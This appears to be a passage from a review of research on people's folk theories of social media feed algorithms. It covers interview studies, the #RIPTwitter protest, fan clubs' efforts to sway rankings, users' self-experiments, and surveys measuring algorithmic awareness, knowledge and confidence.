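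This contrast could have several causes. Karizat and colleagues asked about identity, which may have encouraged participants to think of it as a reason. Felaco's participants were ordinary users, and most described themselves as "view-only", so few had videos of their own that could lose visibility. They also lived in another country and answered two years after the American study came out. Felaco points out that people can see recommendations change from day to day but seldom notice moderation, the removal or restriction of content, unless it affects something they posted.

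The same participants said much more about recommendation. Most recognised that TikTok tailors the For You page automatically. A 26-year-old had chosen "sports" as an interest when he joined and at first saw all kinds of sport. He scrolled quickly past everything except football, and the other sports gradually disappeared. Others thought TikTok also used what they did elsewhere, such as on Google or Instagram. A minority had no explanation.

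People who knew that the feed responds to them didn't always try to influence it. One participant said she could interact more with TikTok to get better videos, but waited for them to appear, perhaps out of laziness. Others advised Chiara to like more posts and use the "Not interested" button. Only one described a trick, refreshing the feed when it became repetitive.

Some of Felaco's participants believed that "they" listen through phone microphones, and that talking about a subject brings more videos and ads about it. Felaco treats this as a denial that an algorithm exists, because it involves people secretly recording conversations. Malhotra heard a similar belief in India but grouped it with the view that activity outside an app affects its recommendations. Malhotra's reading seems more natural, since someone can believe both that a phone records speech and that software uses the recording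 to choose videos. This disagreement makes the studies harder to compare, because the same statement from a user would count as unawareness of the algorithm in one and as a theory about it in the other.

Other interviewees accepted that TikTok had recognised their identity but objected to what it showed them as a result. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) drew on a survey of 59 people and on bilingual interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users, which included visual prompts. It reports that users built feeds that affirmed their identity, but that violence, stereotypes and assumptions about language interrupted them. These users get a crude version of Latinx content, whereas the Identity Strainer Theory would predict a lack of it.

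TikTok users can also find it flattering or interesting to see themselves reflected in the feed. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) studied 24 users and found that they recognised parts of themselves in the feed and in the strangers it showed them. Lee and colleagues compare the feed to a crystal, because it reflects several sides of a person and the reflection changes over time.

Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) were more worried about what their feeds might reveal. The paper describes users who believed that algorithms treat all content as emotionally equal, reveal more about users than those users intended, and exploit their interactions. They were especially concerned about mental health content. A user who looks at a post about depression may be ill, curious or worried about a friend, and these participants didn't trust the system to tell these reasons apart or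 to keep the interest private.

### Whether users think they are in control

Many of these beliefs are more about what a feed does to people than about how it picks posts. DeVito and colleagues call beliefs about an algorithm's specific workings and criteria "operational" theories and broader beliefs about its effects "abstract" ones. Most of the ten Facebook theories are operational. The Norwegian media researchers Brita Ytre-Arne and Hallvard Moe (2020) proposed five mostly abstract ones, in which people see algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative.

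Participants in later studies give examples of all five:

- Confining: two of Malhotra's interviewees said that algorithms kept them among opinions like their own.
- Practical: another said that nobody could sift through millions of posts alone, so it helped to have something do it.
- Reductive: in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which compared feeds that young adults had curated with one designed to maximise engagement, some participants complained that the latter reduced people to narrow profiles based on a few interactions.
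- Intangible: several of Felaco's participants could see that something was happening to the characters but couldn't say what.
- Exploitative: one of Malhotra's interviewees thought that everything was there to induce shopping at three or five in the morning.

Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, tested the five categories in 20 interviews with active Instagram users of various ages and nationalities. They found all five, in somewhat altered form, and added three. Some users saw the algorithm as controllable, something they could influence or manage. Some saw it as representative. They thought a person's feed gives clues to that person's interests and identity, and they used other people's feeds to understand those people. Others saw the algorithm as influential because they thought it shapes what people think and do.

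The controllable theory overlaps with Personal Engagement and Control Panel, but it includes the stronger belief that users are in charge of the feed. A Facebook user could believe that commenting on a friend's posts brings more of them without feeling in charge. Prenga, Horneber and Brechtelsbauer (2025) quote a user in the title of an earlier paper from the Instagram project, "Now my Algorithm is Perfect". The user speaks of the algorithm as if it were a possession that one can adjust until it is right. The researchers found that users who believed they controlled the algorithm were often unaware of how much it influenced their behaviour.

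This finding is hard to reconcile with the influential theory in the later paper, under which users do recognise such influence. The later interviews may have included people with different views. People may also believe that algorithms shape opinions in general without noticing it in their own case, so the same person could give different theories when asked about "people" and about "you".

A sense of control may depend on whether people like what they see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the participants most satisfied with their feeds emphasized their own role in shaping them. One said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Dissatisfied participants felt that the algorithm had an agenda unrelated to their preferences. People who work on their feeds may end up with better ones, but people who happen to have a good feed may also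 take credit for it. Interviews at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far the theories depend on culture

Much of this research comes from the United States and Europe, and Malhotra's interviews offer a partial check on it. Malhotra interviewed 30 people in a mixture of English and Hindi between May and August 2024. Most were upper-middle-class, and 24 lived in Delhi. The participants talked mainly about Instagram.

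Their most common theory was personal engagement, the belief that scrolling, liking and commenting bring more of the same. Eslami and colleagues had found this theory among Facebook users in Illinois more than a decade earlier. It turned up again on a different platform and in another country, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on local culture. Both groups had used systems that respond to what people do, so they could have formed the theory independently.

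Malhotra makes a stronger cultural claim about a second theory, friend engagement, in which some participants believed that their friends' activity affected their own recommendations. One participant, Ruchi, worried that if other people's searches appeared in her feed, her own would appear in theirs. Malhotra suggests that this view of personalisation as shared reflects the importance of interdependence in Indian culture, and contrasts it with research that treats personalisation as individual.

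The suggestion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Alvarado and colleagues' participants in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany also thought that other users affected their recommendations, and the Global Popularity Theory gives other people's likes a central role. A simpler possible explanation is that Indian users had noticed the effects of collaborative filtering, which makes one person's recommendations depend on other people's behaviour. To show that culture made the difference, a researcher would have to ask the same questions of comparable users of the same app in several countries.

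Local circumstances explain some beliefs better than values do. Several participants suspected that their private WhatsApp messages affected what they saw on Instagram. Malhotra connects this suspicion with how central WhatsApp is to communication in India, and participants also knew that Meta owns both services. People in a country where few use WhatsApp would have less reason to suspect this, whatever their values.

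Culture is easier to see in the comparisons people make. The title of Malhotra's paper comes from Geeta, who said that Instagram could predict what she wanted because it had her *kundli*, the birth chart used in Vedic astrology. Her idea resembles the Eye of Providence Theory, but with an Indian image for a system that knows more than it should. Karan used karma, the idea that a person's actions determine what happens to them, to explain the belief that users are responsible for their own feeds. But the satisfied news reader who claimed to curate their feed alone expressed a similar belief without mentioning karma. Karma may make the belief easier to express or more persuasive in India, but people can evidently arrive at it without that concept.

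Social class also affected what participants said. Several contrasted themselves with "the masses", who they thought had no idea that algorithms existed. Malhotra argues that knowing about algorithms works as cultural capital, a resource that gives people status, and concedes that an interviewer from the same class may have encouraged such remarks. People who treat this knowledge as a mark of status have a reason to sound certain, so a confident interview answer may reflect social position as much as understanding.

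### What small samples can establish

One participant is enough to show that a belief exists. Even a rare belief can be useful to designers and teachers, because it may be a misunderstanding they hadn't thought of. Interviews also let researchers ask what a person means and how their beliefs connect.

A small sample can still miss beliefs. Suppose that a share *p* of users hold a certain theory, and that everyone who holds it would mention it if interviewed. In a random sample of *n* people, the chance that at least one person mentions it is

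1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of users hold a theory, the chance that at least one participant holds it is about 87% with 40 participants but only 54% with 15. If 1% of users hold it, the chance is only about one in three even with 40 participants. The chance that a researcher hears the theory is probably lower, since people don't mention everything they believe.

Estimating how common a belief is requires a large random sample. Eight of the 40 Facebook users, or 20%, could think of no way to change their feeds. If the 40 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 10% to 35%. Eslami and colleagues didn't draw a random sample, so even this range can't be applied to Facebook users in general. Felaco recruited participants through a call on a research assistant's personal TikTok account, and Malhotra through a flyer on social media, personal contacts and referrals.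 People who respond to such invitations may be more interested in social media than those who don't, and people tend to refer others like themselves.

Counts of mentions in open interviews are also hard to interpret because participants don't all get the same follow-up questions. If six out of 20 people bring up surveillance, the other 14 may reject the idea, or the topic may not have come up. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) avoided this problem by collecting metaphors for Facebook and Twitter in a standard way, from 3,375 people in its first study alone. But a survey of that size leaves little room to ask each person what they meant.

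Many of Malhotra's participants were sure that older or less educated Indians don't know that algorithms exist. The interviews are good evidence that some city dwellers believe this, but a survey that includes older and less educated Indians would be needed to find out whether it is true.

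## How these beliefs form and change in ordinary use

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter about what they believed about their feeds and how they came to believe it. Participants were 19 to 25 years old, and most were students at a university in the American Midwest. They talked mainly about what determined who saw their own posts.

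Whenever a participant stated a belief about the platform, the interviewer asked where it came from. The interviewer also made an index card for each factor the participant had mentioned, and the participant arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform used those factors. The interviewer then added cards for factors from earlier research, such as location and trending content, and the participant could redo the arrangement. If participants asked whether they were right, the interviewers said that they didn't know.

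### Where the beliefs come from

Most participants (89%) had drawn on the platform itself to form their beliefs. Some had noticed patterns in their feeds. One participant saw weightlifting videos on Instagram's Explore page, while the participant's brother saw cats and professional wrestling. The participant guessed that the wrestling appeared because the brother had once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it. Others reasoned from what they didn't see. An exchange student from Singapore saw no sign that Instagram favoured posts by friends in the United States, and concluded that location didn't matter. The comparison is sensible, but the student may have been closer to the friends in Singapore, and closeness could have outweighed location.

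The app's buttons were another source of evidence. One Facebook user saw an option to hide similar content and inferred that the content of posts must be important to the ranking. A button suggests that the company collects a signal, but not how much that signal affects the ranking. People also reasoned from what they thought the company wanted. One participant believed that Instagram put celebrities first because it made money from them.

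Half of the participants combined such observations with information from outside the platform, mostly from friends, partners and the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed. Years later, the participant's boyfriend missed one of their posts and explained that Facebook filtered posts by how often people liked each other's. His explanation matched the participant's suspicion and convinced them. But he was relying on a Reddit post, which may have come from another user who had noticed the same pattern and made the same guess.

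Participants who relied only on the platform all scored above the group's average on a test of web skills, and those who relied only on outside sources all scored below it. One person who relied on outside sources had tagged friends freely on Facebook without realising how many people would see the tags, until a friend called to complain and explained the privacy settings. The subgroups were small, so the link with skill is tentative.

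### How firmly people hold them

DeVito and colleagues classed 60.7% of participants' theories as malleable and 28.6% as rigid, and couldn't classify the rest. One participant with a malleable theory used three times as many factors after seeing the extra cards. Another asserted a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. A participant with a rigid theory rejected every new card and repeatedly said they trusted their own observations.

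People with rigid theories tended to extrapolate from what they saw on the platform, with little input from anyone else. Perhaps they had never heard a competing explanation, or were too sure of themselves to ask for one.

The malleability finding depends partly on the cards, so it is weaker support for teaching people about feeds than it looks. A card from a researcher is a hint that the factor matters, even if the researcher says there are no wrong answers, and adding it to an arrangement takes no effort. The researchers did not interview participants again later, so it is unclear whether they kept their new factors or forgot them, as Bill forgot the theory he formed while talking to Kempton.

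The beliefs also had more parts than the single-factor theories in earlier research. Participants typically combined several observations, a tip or two and some guesses about the company into one explanation. Someone who learns that one part is wrong can drop it and keep the others.

### What happens when the feed changes

A theory that once worked can fail when the company changes the feed. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users in the United States through seven weeks of written and drawn exercises in the summer of 2019, then interviewed each of them. She chose this group because a post that reaches the wrong audience can seriously harm them, so they have reason to think about who sees what. She excluded influencers and social media professionals.

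DeVito sorted the participants' theories into four levels of complexity:

- **Basic awareness:** software does something to the feed, but the user can't say what. One participant's drawing put it down to "internet magic".
- **Causal powers:** the software has a specific effect, such as choosing which posts friends see, but the user doesn't know what the choice depends on.
- **Mechanistic fragments:** the user names several factors, such as likes, time of posting and closeness to the author.
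- **Mechanistic ordering:** the user also has an account of how the factors fit together. For example, the platform first picks out posts by close friends and then ranks them by how often the user has commented on each friend's posts.

She calls users at the first two levels functional theorists, because they think about what the system does, and users at the other two structural theorists, because they think about how it works. The levels measure how complex a theory is, not how accurate it is, so a user could have an elaborate theory that is wrong.

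In DeVito's model, users start to revise their theories when they notice a change, whether or not the company has made one. They then have to work out what has changed, which is hard. Every participant had noticed changes to visible features, and all but three had noticed some change in how an algorithm behaved. Yet when DeVito asked about algorithmic changes, nearly half of the changes they listed were to features. A user who blames a new layout for a fall in likes that the algorithm caused will try the wrong fix.

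Next, the user decides whether to adapt. Participants saw adapting as work, and some resented having to relearn an app that would soon change again. Their decision depended largely on what DeVito calls platform spirit, the user's idea of what a platform is and what it is for. They usually tried to adapt to changes that fitted this idea. When a change conflicted with it, most left the platform, or used it much less if they couldn't do without it. One participant had valued Tumblr as a place to explore sexuality and left after it banned adult content.

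A user who decides to adapt gathers information and forms a provisional theory of how the feed works. The user checks the theory against further observations or other people's advice, and may then look for more information. Next, the user adjusts existing habits, such as what to post or which settings to use, and uses the results to revise the theory.

Functional theorists often stopped early in this process. They watched and waited, or tested a little, and two of them allowed about an hour to get used to an update. Some found explanations too long or too complicated. Structural theorists consulted more sources and experimented more. Their theories were also easier to adjust than a belief in "internet magic", because they had separate parts. A user who thinks that likes, timing and closeness all matter, for example, can respond to a surprise by deciding that timing matters less.

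A few participants insisted that a single factor explained the whole feed. DeVito had too few of them to draw firm conclusions, but they seemed to have trouble noticing algorithmic changes, rely too much on their own observations and feel helpless. This suggests that it helps to know of several mechanisms rather than only one.

DeVito compared people at different levels and didn't report watching anyone move between them. She argues that vague awareness can grow into a structural theory, drawing on psychological research in which knowing what a device does helps people learn how it works. People who like tinkering may both form detailed theories and keep going when a feed changes, so the theories may not be why they persist. She also expects that her participants were more aware of algorithms than the general population.

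### The #RIPTwitter protest

People can also form theories about an algorithm they have never used. In 2016, Twitter users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter after an article reported that the chronological timeline would end. Twitter had not announced this change, and DeVito and colleagues write that it didn't make the change the article described. The protesters were reacting to a rumour, and based their theories on what they knew of Twitter, Facebook and companies in general.

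The researchers also coded some of the tweets by hand for emotional tone and type of reaction. Of these, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. They then trained software on the hand-coded tweets and used it to classify the rest, with similar results. The hashtag would have attracted opponents, but the researchers also searched for hashtags that people use to praise Twitter and found almost nothing.

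The hand-coded tweets contained 2,321 theories of six kinds:

| Theory | What the algorithm would do | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 778 |
| Opposition | Do away with the chronological timeline | 713 |
| Popularity | Favour popular posts or accounts | 270 |
| Platform-directed | Show what Twitter wanted people to see | 266 |
| Relevance | Pick what it calculated that the user wanted | 181 |
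| Comparison | Work just like another platform | 113 |

DeVito and colleagues conclude that people resisted mainly because the change would violate their expectations of Twitter. Some named specific things they would lose, such as live commentary on sport or prompt news of an earthquake, but many more were simply angry.

More specific theories tended to go with more specific complaints. In tweets that put the change down to money, 69% of the theories were platform-directed, while in tweets that expressed only general anger, 47% were generic. The coders took both the theory and the reaction from the same tweet, so this pattern doesn't show that the theories shaped the protest. A tweet complaining that Twitter is copying Facebook, for example, would probably count as both a complaint about copying and a comparison theory. People may also have been angry first and found a theory afterwards.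 Tweets were limited to 140 characters, so people who didn't mention a theory may still have had one.

### Learning in groups

People whose income depends on a feed have good reason to share what they know about it. In *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip*, Bishop (2019) studied how video creators do this. She defines algorithmic gossip as theories and strategies about recommender algorithms that people develop together, share and use to keep their visibility and income steady. Bishop treats this gossip as a serious source of information about how algorithms work. It also led creators to upload frequently and produce feminised beauty content, because they had gathered that such videos did better.

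*Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers on selling theories of how to get seen on YouTube. Their customers can't easily check the advice, and an expert who admits to guessing will probably sell less of it. *Learning the algorithm* (2026) reports that YouTube creators still put a great deal of effort into "learning the algorithm".

Fan clubs test their theories on a much larger scale. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years (2021 to 2023) with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, some with more than a million followers. The clubs support pop idols by coordinating fans to like, share, comment on and replay videos, hoping that algorithms will make the idols more visible. The researchers took part in this work, and the organisers sometimes adopted their suggestions.

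The organisers call their method "decoding". They collect tutorials published by other fan clubs, combine the parts that seem plausible, ask their own followers to carry out the instructions, and then revise the instructions based on the results. One organiser heard from an employee of Sina, Weibo's parent company, that a topic was more likely to trend if fans concentrated on the post at the top of it. She included this in a new tutorial. The club's next topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the tutorial worked.

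She took those two hours as verification, but the topic might have trended wherever the fans had clicked, because so many took part. To find out, the club would have needed to run similar campaigns with and without the new instruction. A club that wants its idol to trend has little reason to leave the instruction out just to make a comparison.

One clear advantage of groups is that they see far more cases than any individual. Fans of idols on the video site BiliBili had heard that a video needed 100,000 plays in 24 hours, plus a certain number of likes, shares and comments, to make the trending list. They then found videos that made the list with fewer plays, and others that passed the threshold but didn't make it. This discredited the rumour but didn't give the fans a better explanation. One organiser said that all they could do was keep experimenting.

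Fan groups with different viewing habits can also draw opposite advice from the same theory. Chinese fans recommend watching an idol's YouTube videos while logged out, whereas international fan groups recommend logging in. The organiser who explained this believed that YouTube counts only three to five plays a day from each logged-in user. If so, fans who replay a video many times should log out, and those who watch it only a few times should log in so that every play counts.

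Even a detailed theory may reach ordinary fans only as a simple rule. Organisers believed that long chains of replies made a Weibo comment more visible if the fans replying had paid memberships and a record of frequent interaction. Otherwise, they thought, Weibo might treat the replies as the work of bots. Clubs for Korean pop idols, which are smaller and easier to manage in China, let fans who met these conditions use the tactic, but clubs for Chinese celebrities had too many followers to supervise and told everyone to avoid it. Xiao and colleagues also report that Weibo revised its rules for ranking comments several times after fans' efforts to control them drew public criticism, so the clubs' experiments helped to make their own findings obsolete.

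### Testing a theory on one's own feed

Most people have only one feed to experiment with. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023 about unwanted videos they had tried to get rid of, including wedding videos, weight-loss tips and stand-up comedy.

Several participants traced the unwanted videos to a single event. One said that a friend had borrowed his phone to search for a health problem, and that videos about antibiotics had appeared on his For You page ever since. Another complained of five weeks of videos after one search. Others blamed what their friends were watching, or a video that had played repeatedly while the phone was unattended.

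They then acted on their theories. Nine of the 14 swiped away from unwanted videos quickly because they believed TikTok measured how long they watched. Four tried to crowd out the unwanted videos by searching for or commenting on things they liked. Two unfollowed accounts, and one of them kept track of whether the feed had changed after each new follow. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 Chinese users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, who also deliberately skipped, clicked and searched to steer their recommendations. The researchers call this "intentional implicit feedback", since recommender systems usually treat such actions as unplanned signs of what a person likes.

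On TikTok, most of these efforts seemed to fail. Vera and Ghosh use the term "algorithmic persistence" for the perception that unwanted videos keep coming however hard the user resists them. They chose participants who had complaints about unwanted videos, so anyone who had solved the problem with one tap on "Not interested" would have had little reason to volunteer.

Users can't easily tell whether a tactic has worked on their own feed, mainly because they have no other feed to compare it with. To know what swiping achieved, they would have to see what TikTok would have shown them if they hadn't swiped. The auditors who ran paired bots on TikTok found that even identical accounts get different videos, so some day-to-day change is likely whatever the user does.

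People also tend to start a test when the feed is at its worst. Suppose one in ten of the videos a woman sees is about weddings, chosen at random, and nothing she does affects this. A session of 50 videos will contain five wedding videos on average, but occasionally eight or more. If she starts swiping them away after a session with eight, there is an 88% chance that the next session will have fewer, and she will probably conclude that swiping works.

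Delays make it harder for users to tell whether an action worked. The participants who unfollowed accounts expected TikTok to take some time to respond. This is reasonable, since X's feed, for example, can take a few minutes to reflect a user's actions. But someone who expects a delay of unknown length can always explain a failure by saying that it is too early to tell. If the videos eventually disappear, the user is likely to credit whatever they tried last, even if an earlier action was responsible or the trend had passed.

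Several things usually change at once, too. A user fed up with wedding videos may swipe faster, search for cookery and unfollow a newly engaged friend in the same week. Meanwhile, the ranking system keeps updating based on other people's behaviour, and the company may adjust the system's weights. The man with the antibiotics videos also shared his account with his wife, so her viewing may have affected what he saw.

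Tests are easier to interpret when a control has a definite result. One participant filtered out words such as "marriage", "engaged" and "bridesmaids". The filter removed videos labelled with those words, as intended, but wedding videos with other hashtags still got through. She could be fairly sure what the filter did, but not what the ranking system had inferred from her use of it.

One participant in DeVito's study came closer to running a real experiment. This user suspected that Facebook's reactions had different effects and recruited nine friends to test this. The ten of them picked five people outside their circle, five pages and five Facebook groups that they all followed. Three clicked only "like" on posts from these sources, three clicked only "love", three reacted as they normally would and one didn't react at all. They charted how often the posts appeared and found that clicking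 "love" brought more of them.

Unlike most users, they compared people who behaved differently over the same period. But each of the ten had a different history on Facebook, and with only three people in a group, one unusual feed could have produced the result. They also knew what they were testing while they counted. Vera and Ghosh suggest using automated accounts to check whether unwanted videos really persist on TikTok, because such accounts can start without a history and differ in only one action.

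## What surveys show about awareness, knowledge and confidence

To find out how common a belief is, researchers have to ask hundreds or thousands of people the same questions. They write the questions in advance, so they decide which beliefs to ask about and, in a knowledge test, which answers are right.

### Collecting metaphors

French and Hancock gave their respondents a larger role than most researchers do. They first collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then used factor analysis to group the metaphors in a second study of 1,547 people, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597.

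Factor analysis groups answers that tend to go together. If people who think "spy" describes the feed well usually think the same of "nosy neighbour", whatever they think of "butler", the analysis will put the spy and the neighbour in one group and the butler in another. The researchers then have to judge what the metaphors in each group have in common. French and Hancock found four groups, the same for both platforms, and treated each as a folk theory: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

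These theories describe what the feed is like to deal with more than how it picks posts. A user who sees it as an assistant could believe that it picks posts by likes, friendship or viewing time. The four theories don't correspond to four types of people, since the same person can find a feed both helpful and intrusive. The paper came out in February 2017, before TikTok launched outside China, and today's users might choose different metaphors.

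### Deciding which answers are right

A test of knowledge needs correct answers, which are hard to come by when companies keep most of their ranking systems secret. One solution is to ask only about things that are public. Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries*, did this with nine yes-or-no questions about Facebook and Twitter. They asked, for example, whether:

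- News Feed always shows every news item from the people and organisations you follow
- the actions of users you don't know affect the news in your feed
- the actions of engineers, editors or curators affect it
- the Twitter timeline is in ordinary chronological order.

Even questions about public facts can be hard to score fairly. Twitter let people choose between top and latest tweets, as another of the nine questions implied. A user who had chosen the latest tweets could truthfully say that the timeline was chronological, but would presumably have lost a point.

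In their 2022 algorithm literacy scale, Leyla Dogruel, Philipp Masur and Sven Joeckel tested general principles rather than facts about particular platforms, because they expected the principles to stay true for longer. The final scale has 11 questions on awareness of where algorithms are used and 11 on knowledge of how they work. For awareness, respondents identify which purposes and products involve algorithms, such as product recommendations or smart speakers. For knowledge, they judge, among other things, whether a given result of automated decision-making is plausible.

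They chose the questions by testing 46 candidates on 331 German internet users in July 2019 and the best 32 on another 1,041 that October. To compare people and questions they used a Rasch model, which puts both on one scale:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

Here *p* is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, *θ* is how much the person knows and *δ* is how hard the question is. If *θ* and *δ* are equal, the chance is 50%. The average respondent in October had a *θ* of −0.32 for knowledge, which gives a 42% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (*δ* = 0). The researchers dropped questions that did little to tell people apart, such as whether algorithms use our dreams as data, since 97% of respondents knew that they don't.

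They also checked whether high scorers did better in realistic situations. In one, a woman is watching a German folk singer on YouTube with autoplay on, and respondents had to say whether the next video would be another by the singer or one by an American rapper. High scorers were more likely to pick the singer, which the researchers counted as correct. That answer is sensible, but YouTube might well have played the rapper, so the exercise measures whether people share the researchers' idea of a recommender system.

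General principles can also go out of date. Dogruel and her co-authors included decoys in their first set of questions, which were areas that supposedly don't use algorithms. One was film production, which a respondent could reasonably tick today. The researchers expected the awareness questions to age faster than the knowledge questions, and advised later users to check whether they needed changing.

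Brahim Zarouali, Sophie Boerman and Claes de Vreese introduced the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, or AMCA, in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021). It measures how far people agree with statements about recommendations, rather than marking their answers right or wrong. The statements cover content filtering, automated decisions, the interplay between people and algorithms, and ethical questions. For instance, respondents might rate how far they agree that their own online behaviour affects what they see. The original has 13 statements and a five-point scale, according to *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, in which Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş adapted it for Turkish students.

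In these surveys, researchers decide which statements about platforms are true and count agreement with them as awareness. The statements are broad enough that few experts would dispute them. But people can agree with a plausible statement they had never thought about, and people who tend to agree with most statements will look well informed.

None of these instruments can show whether someone knows which signals matter most. Researchers could now use X's published code to write a question about whether a reply counts for more than a like, but the exact weights change too often to ask about.

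### How much people know

Chung and Wihbey's respondents did better than chance, but not by much. Between April and September 2021, Americans averaged 6.12 correct answers out of nine, Britons 6.05, Mexicans 5.70 and South Koreans 5.16. Guessing every answer would give an average of 4.5. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest, the average American knew about three and the average South Korean between one and two.

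This estimate is rough, because people with a misconception will choose the wrong answer more often than people guessing at random. The quiz also favoured people who tend to say yes. Based on what was publicly known about the two platforms, "yes" was probably the right answer to seven of the nine questions. If so, someone who answered yes to everything would have scored seven, which is above the average in all four countries.

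Dogruel and her co-authors reduced guessing by letting people answer "I don't know". In October 2019, their German respondents correctly answered an average of 6.2 out of 11 awareness questions and 5.1 out of 11 knowledge questions. In that round, 71% correctly answered the easiest of the 18 knowledge questions, and 13% correctly answered the hardest.

In a small study that doesn't represent the public, Eslami and colleagues (2015) found that 62.5% of participants were unaware that a ranking system existed. More recent surveys suggest that basic awareness is common, at least among young adults. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, who completed the AMCA scale with added statements about the motives behind algorithms. Their average was 3.99 out of 5, so they typically agreed with the statements, but an average doesn't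 show how many people are unaware that a ranking system exists.

Some users also act on more advanced knowledge. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked 100 users of recommendation platforms whether they had ever interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds, and 32 said they had. Those 32 must have had some notion that one person's behaviour affects another's recommendations, which is the basis of collaborative filtering. The respondents were recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, so they were not a random sample of users. Even if they had been, the true share could lie anywhere between about 23% and 42%.

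Opinion polls are less clear evidence of awareness, because people can learn that chronological and algorithmic feeds both exist from a question that asks them to choose between the two. In a 2026 American poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, so 72% had a preference. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones.

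### Who knows more

Surveys differ on who knows most. *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults* (Ren and Jiang, 2026) found that people with more education and those who used social media often were more aware of algorithms, while age made no difference. The table compares these results with those of the surveys above. It gives the year of data collection for Dogruel, for Chung and Wihbey, and for Chung, but the year of publication for Ren and Jiang.

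| Survey | Respondents | Age group that scored higher | Education | Social media or internet use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogruel, Masur and Joeckel, 2019 | 1,041 in Germany | Younger | More educated scored higher | Heavier users scored slightly higher |
| Chung and Wihbey, 2021 | 1,415 in the US | Younger | No clear link | No clear link |
| Chung and Wihbey, 2021 | 1,435 in the UK | Younger | No clear link | Heavier users scored higher |
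| Chung and Wihbey, 2021 | 1,798 in South Korea | Younger | More educated scored higher | Heavier users scored higher |
| Chung and Wihbey, 2021 | 784 in Mexico | No clear link | More educated scored higher | Heavier users scored higher |
| Chung, 2025 | 348 in the US, aged 18–25 | No clear link | No clear link | Heavier users scored lower |
| Ren and Jiang, 2026 | 951 in China, aged 18–45 | No clear link | More educated scored higher | Heavier users scored higher |

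No survey found that more education was linked to lower scores. In Germany, education's correlation with awareness and knowledge was about 0.33, roughly twice as strong as that of age. Where age differences existed, they were small. In the United States in 2021, people aged 18 to 24 averaged 6.36 correct answers, and those aged 65 or older averaged 5.73. The two surveys that left out older people were less likely to find an age difference.

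Other characteristics mattered only in some countries. Political views were the strongest predictor in the United States and Britain, where liberals scored higher than conservatives. In South Korea the strongest predictor was gender, with men scoring higher than women. Chung and Wihbey found the low South Korean average notable because the country had the highest level of internet access of the four. But they had asked only about Facebook and Twitter, which their South Korean respondents used less than respondents elsewhere did. A South Korean who understood the feeds of other apps well could still have scored low.

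### Confidence without extra knowledge

A quicker way to measure awareness is to ask people how aware they are. Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher did this with a single question in a Norwegian survey published in 2021. Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2023) also used self-ratings in *Attitudinal and behavioral correlates of algorithmic awareness*, for which they surveyed 990 Americans and 1,117 Germans. They found that age, education and frequency of social media use predicted awareness in both countries. If some groups are more willing than others to call themselves well informed, their confidence will be recorded as knowledge in such surveys.

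Myojung Chung surveyed 1,205 American adults, aged from 18 to over 65. The study appeared in *New Media & Society* in 2026, and Chung (2026) summarised it for Nieman Lab that November in *Confident kids, cautious elders*. Respondents first rated their understanding of how algorithms select, rank and personalise content. Chung then measured their awareness of content filtering, automated decision-making, the use of data and algorithmic bias.

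Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people did, but measured awareness was essentially the same across all age groups. Chung calls the difference between what people believe they know and what they can demonstrate "algorithmic knowledge confidence". Young adults tended to be overconfident and older adults underconfident.

The firmest part of this finding is that young adults feel more confident than older adults with the same level of awareness. It is harder to say whether either group is over- or underconfident in absolute terms, because self-ratings and awareness scores have no natural common scale. Suppose a 20-year-old rates her understanding at 4 out of 5, a 70-year-old rates his at 3, and both score 3.5 on awareness. She looks overconfident and he looks underconfident. If the awareness questions were harder, both might score 2.5 and look overconfident,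 even though their self-ratings hadn't changed.

The flat result also differs from the American figures for 2021, when the youngest group did slightly better. Older people may have caught up, or the questions may explain the difference. The earlier quiz tested facts about Facebook and Twitter, while the 2026 survey covered broader topics that are close to those of the AMCA scale. If Chung again counted agreement with general statements as awareness, she may have missed differences that a harder test would have shown.

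Chung attributes young people's confidence to processing fluency, the ease with which people process familiar things, which they can mistake for understanding. She cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about 63% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use TikTok, compared with 12% of those aged 65 or over. Someone who sees a feed respond to them every day can start to feel that they know how it works. Older people get this feeling less often, so they rate themselves more cautiously.

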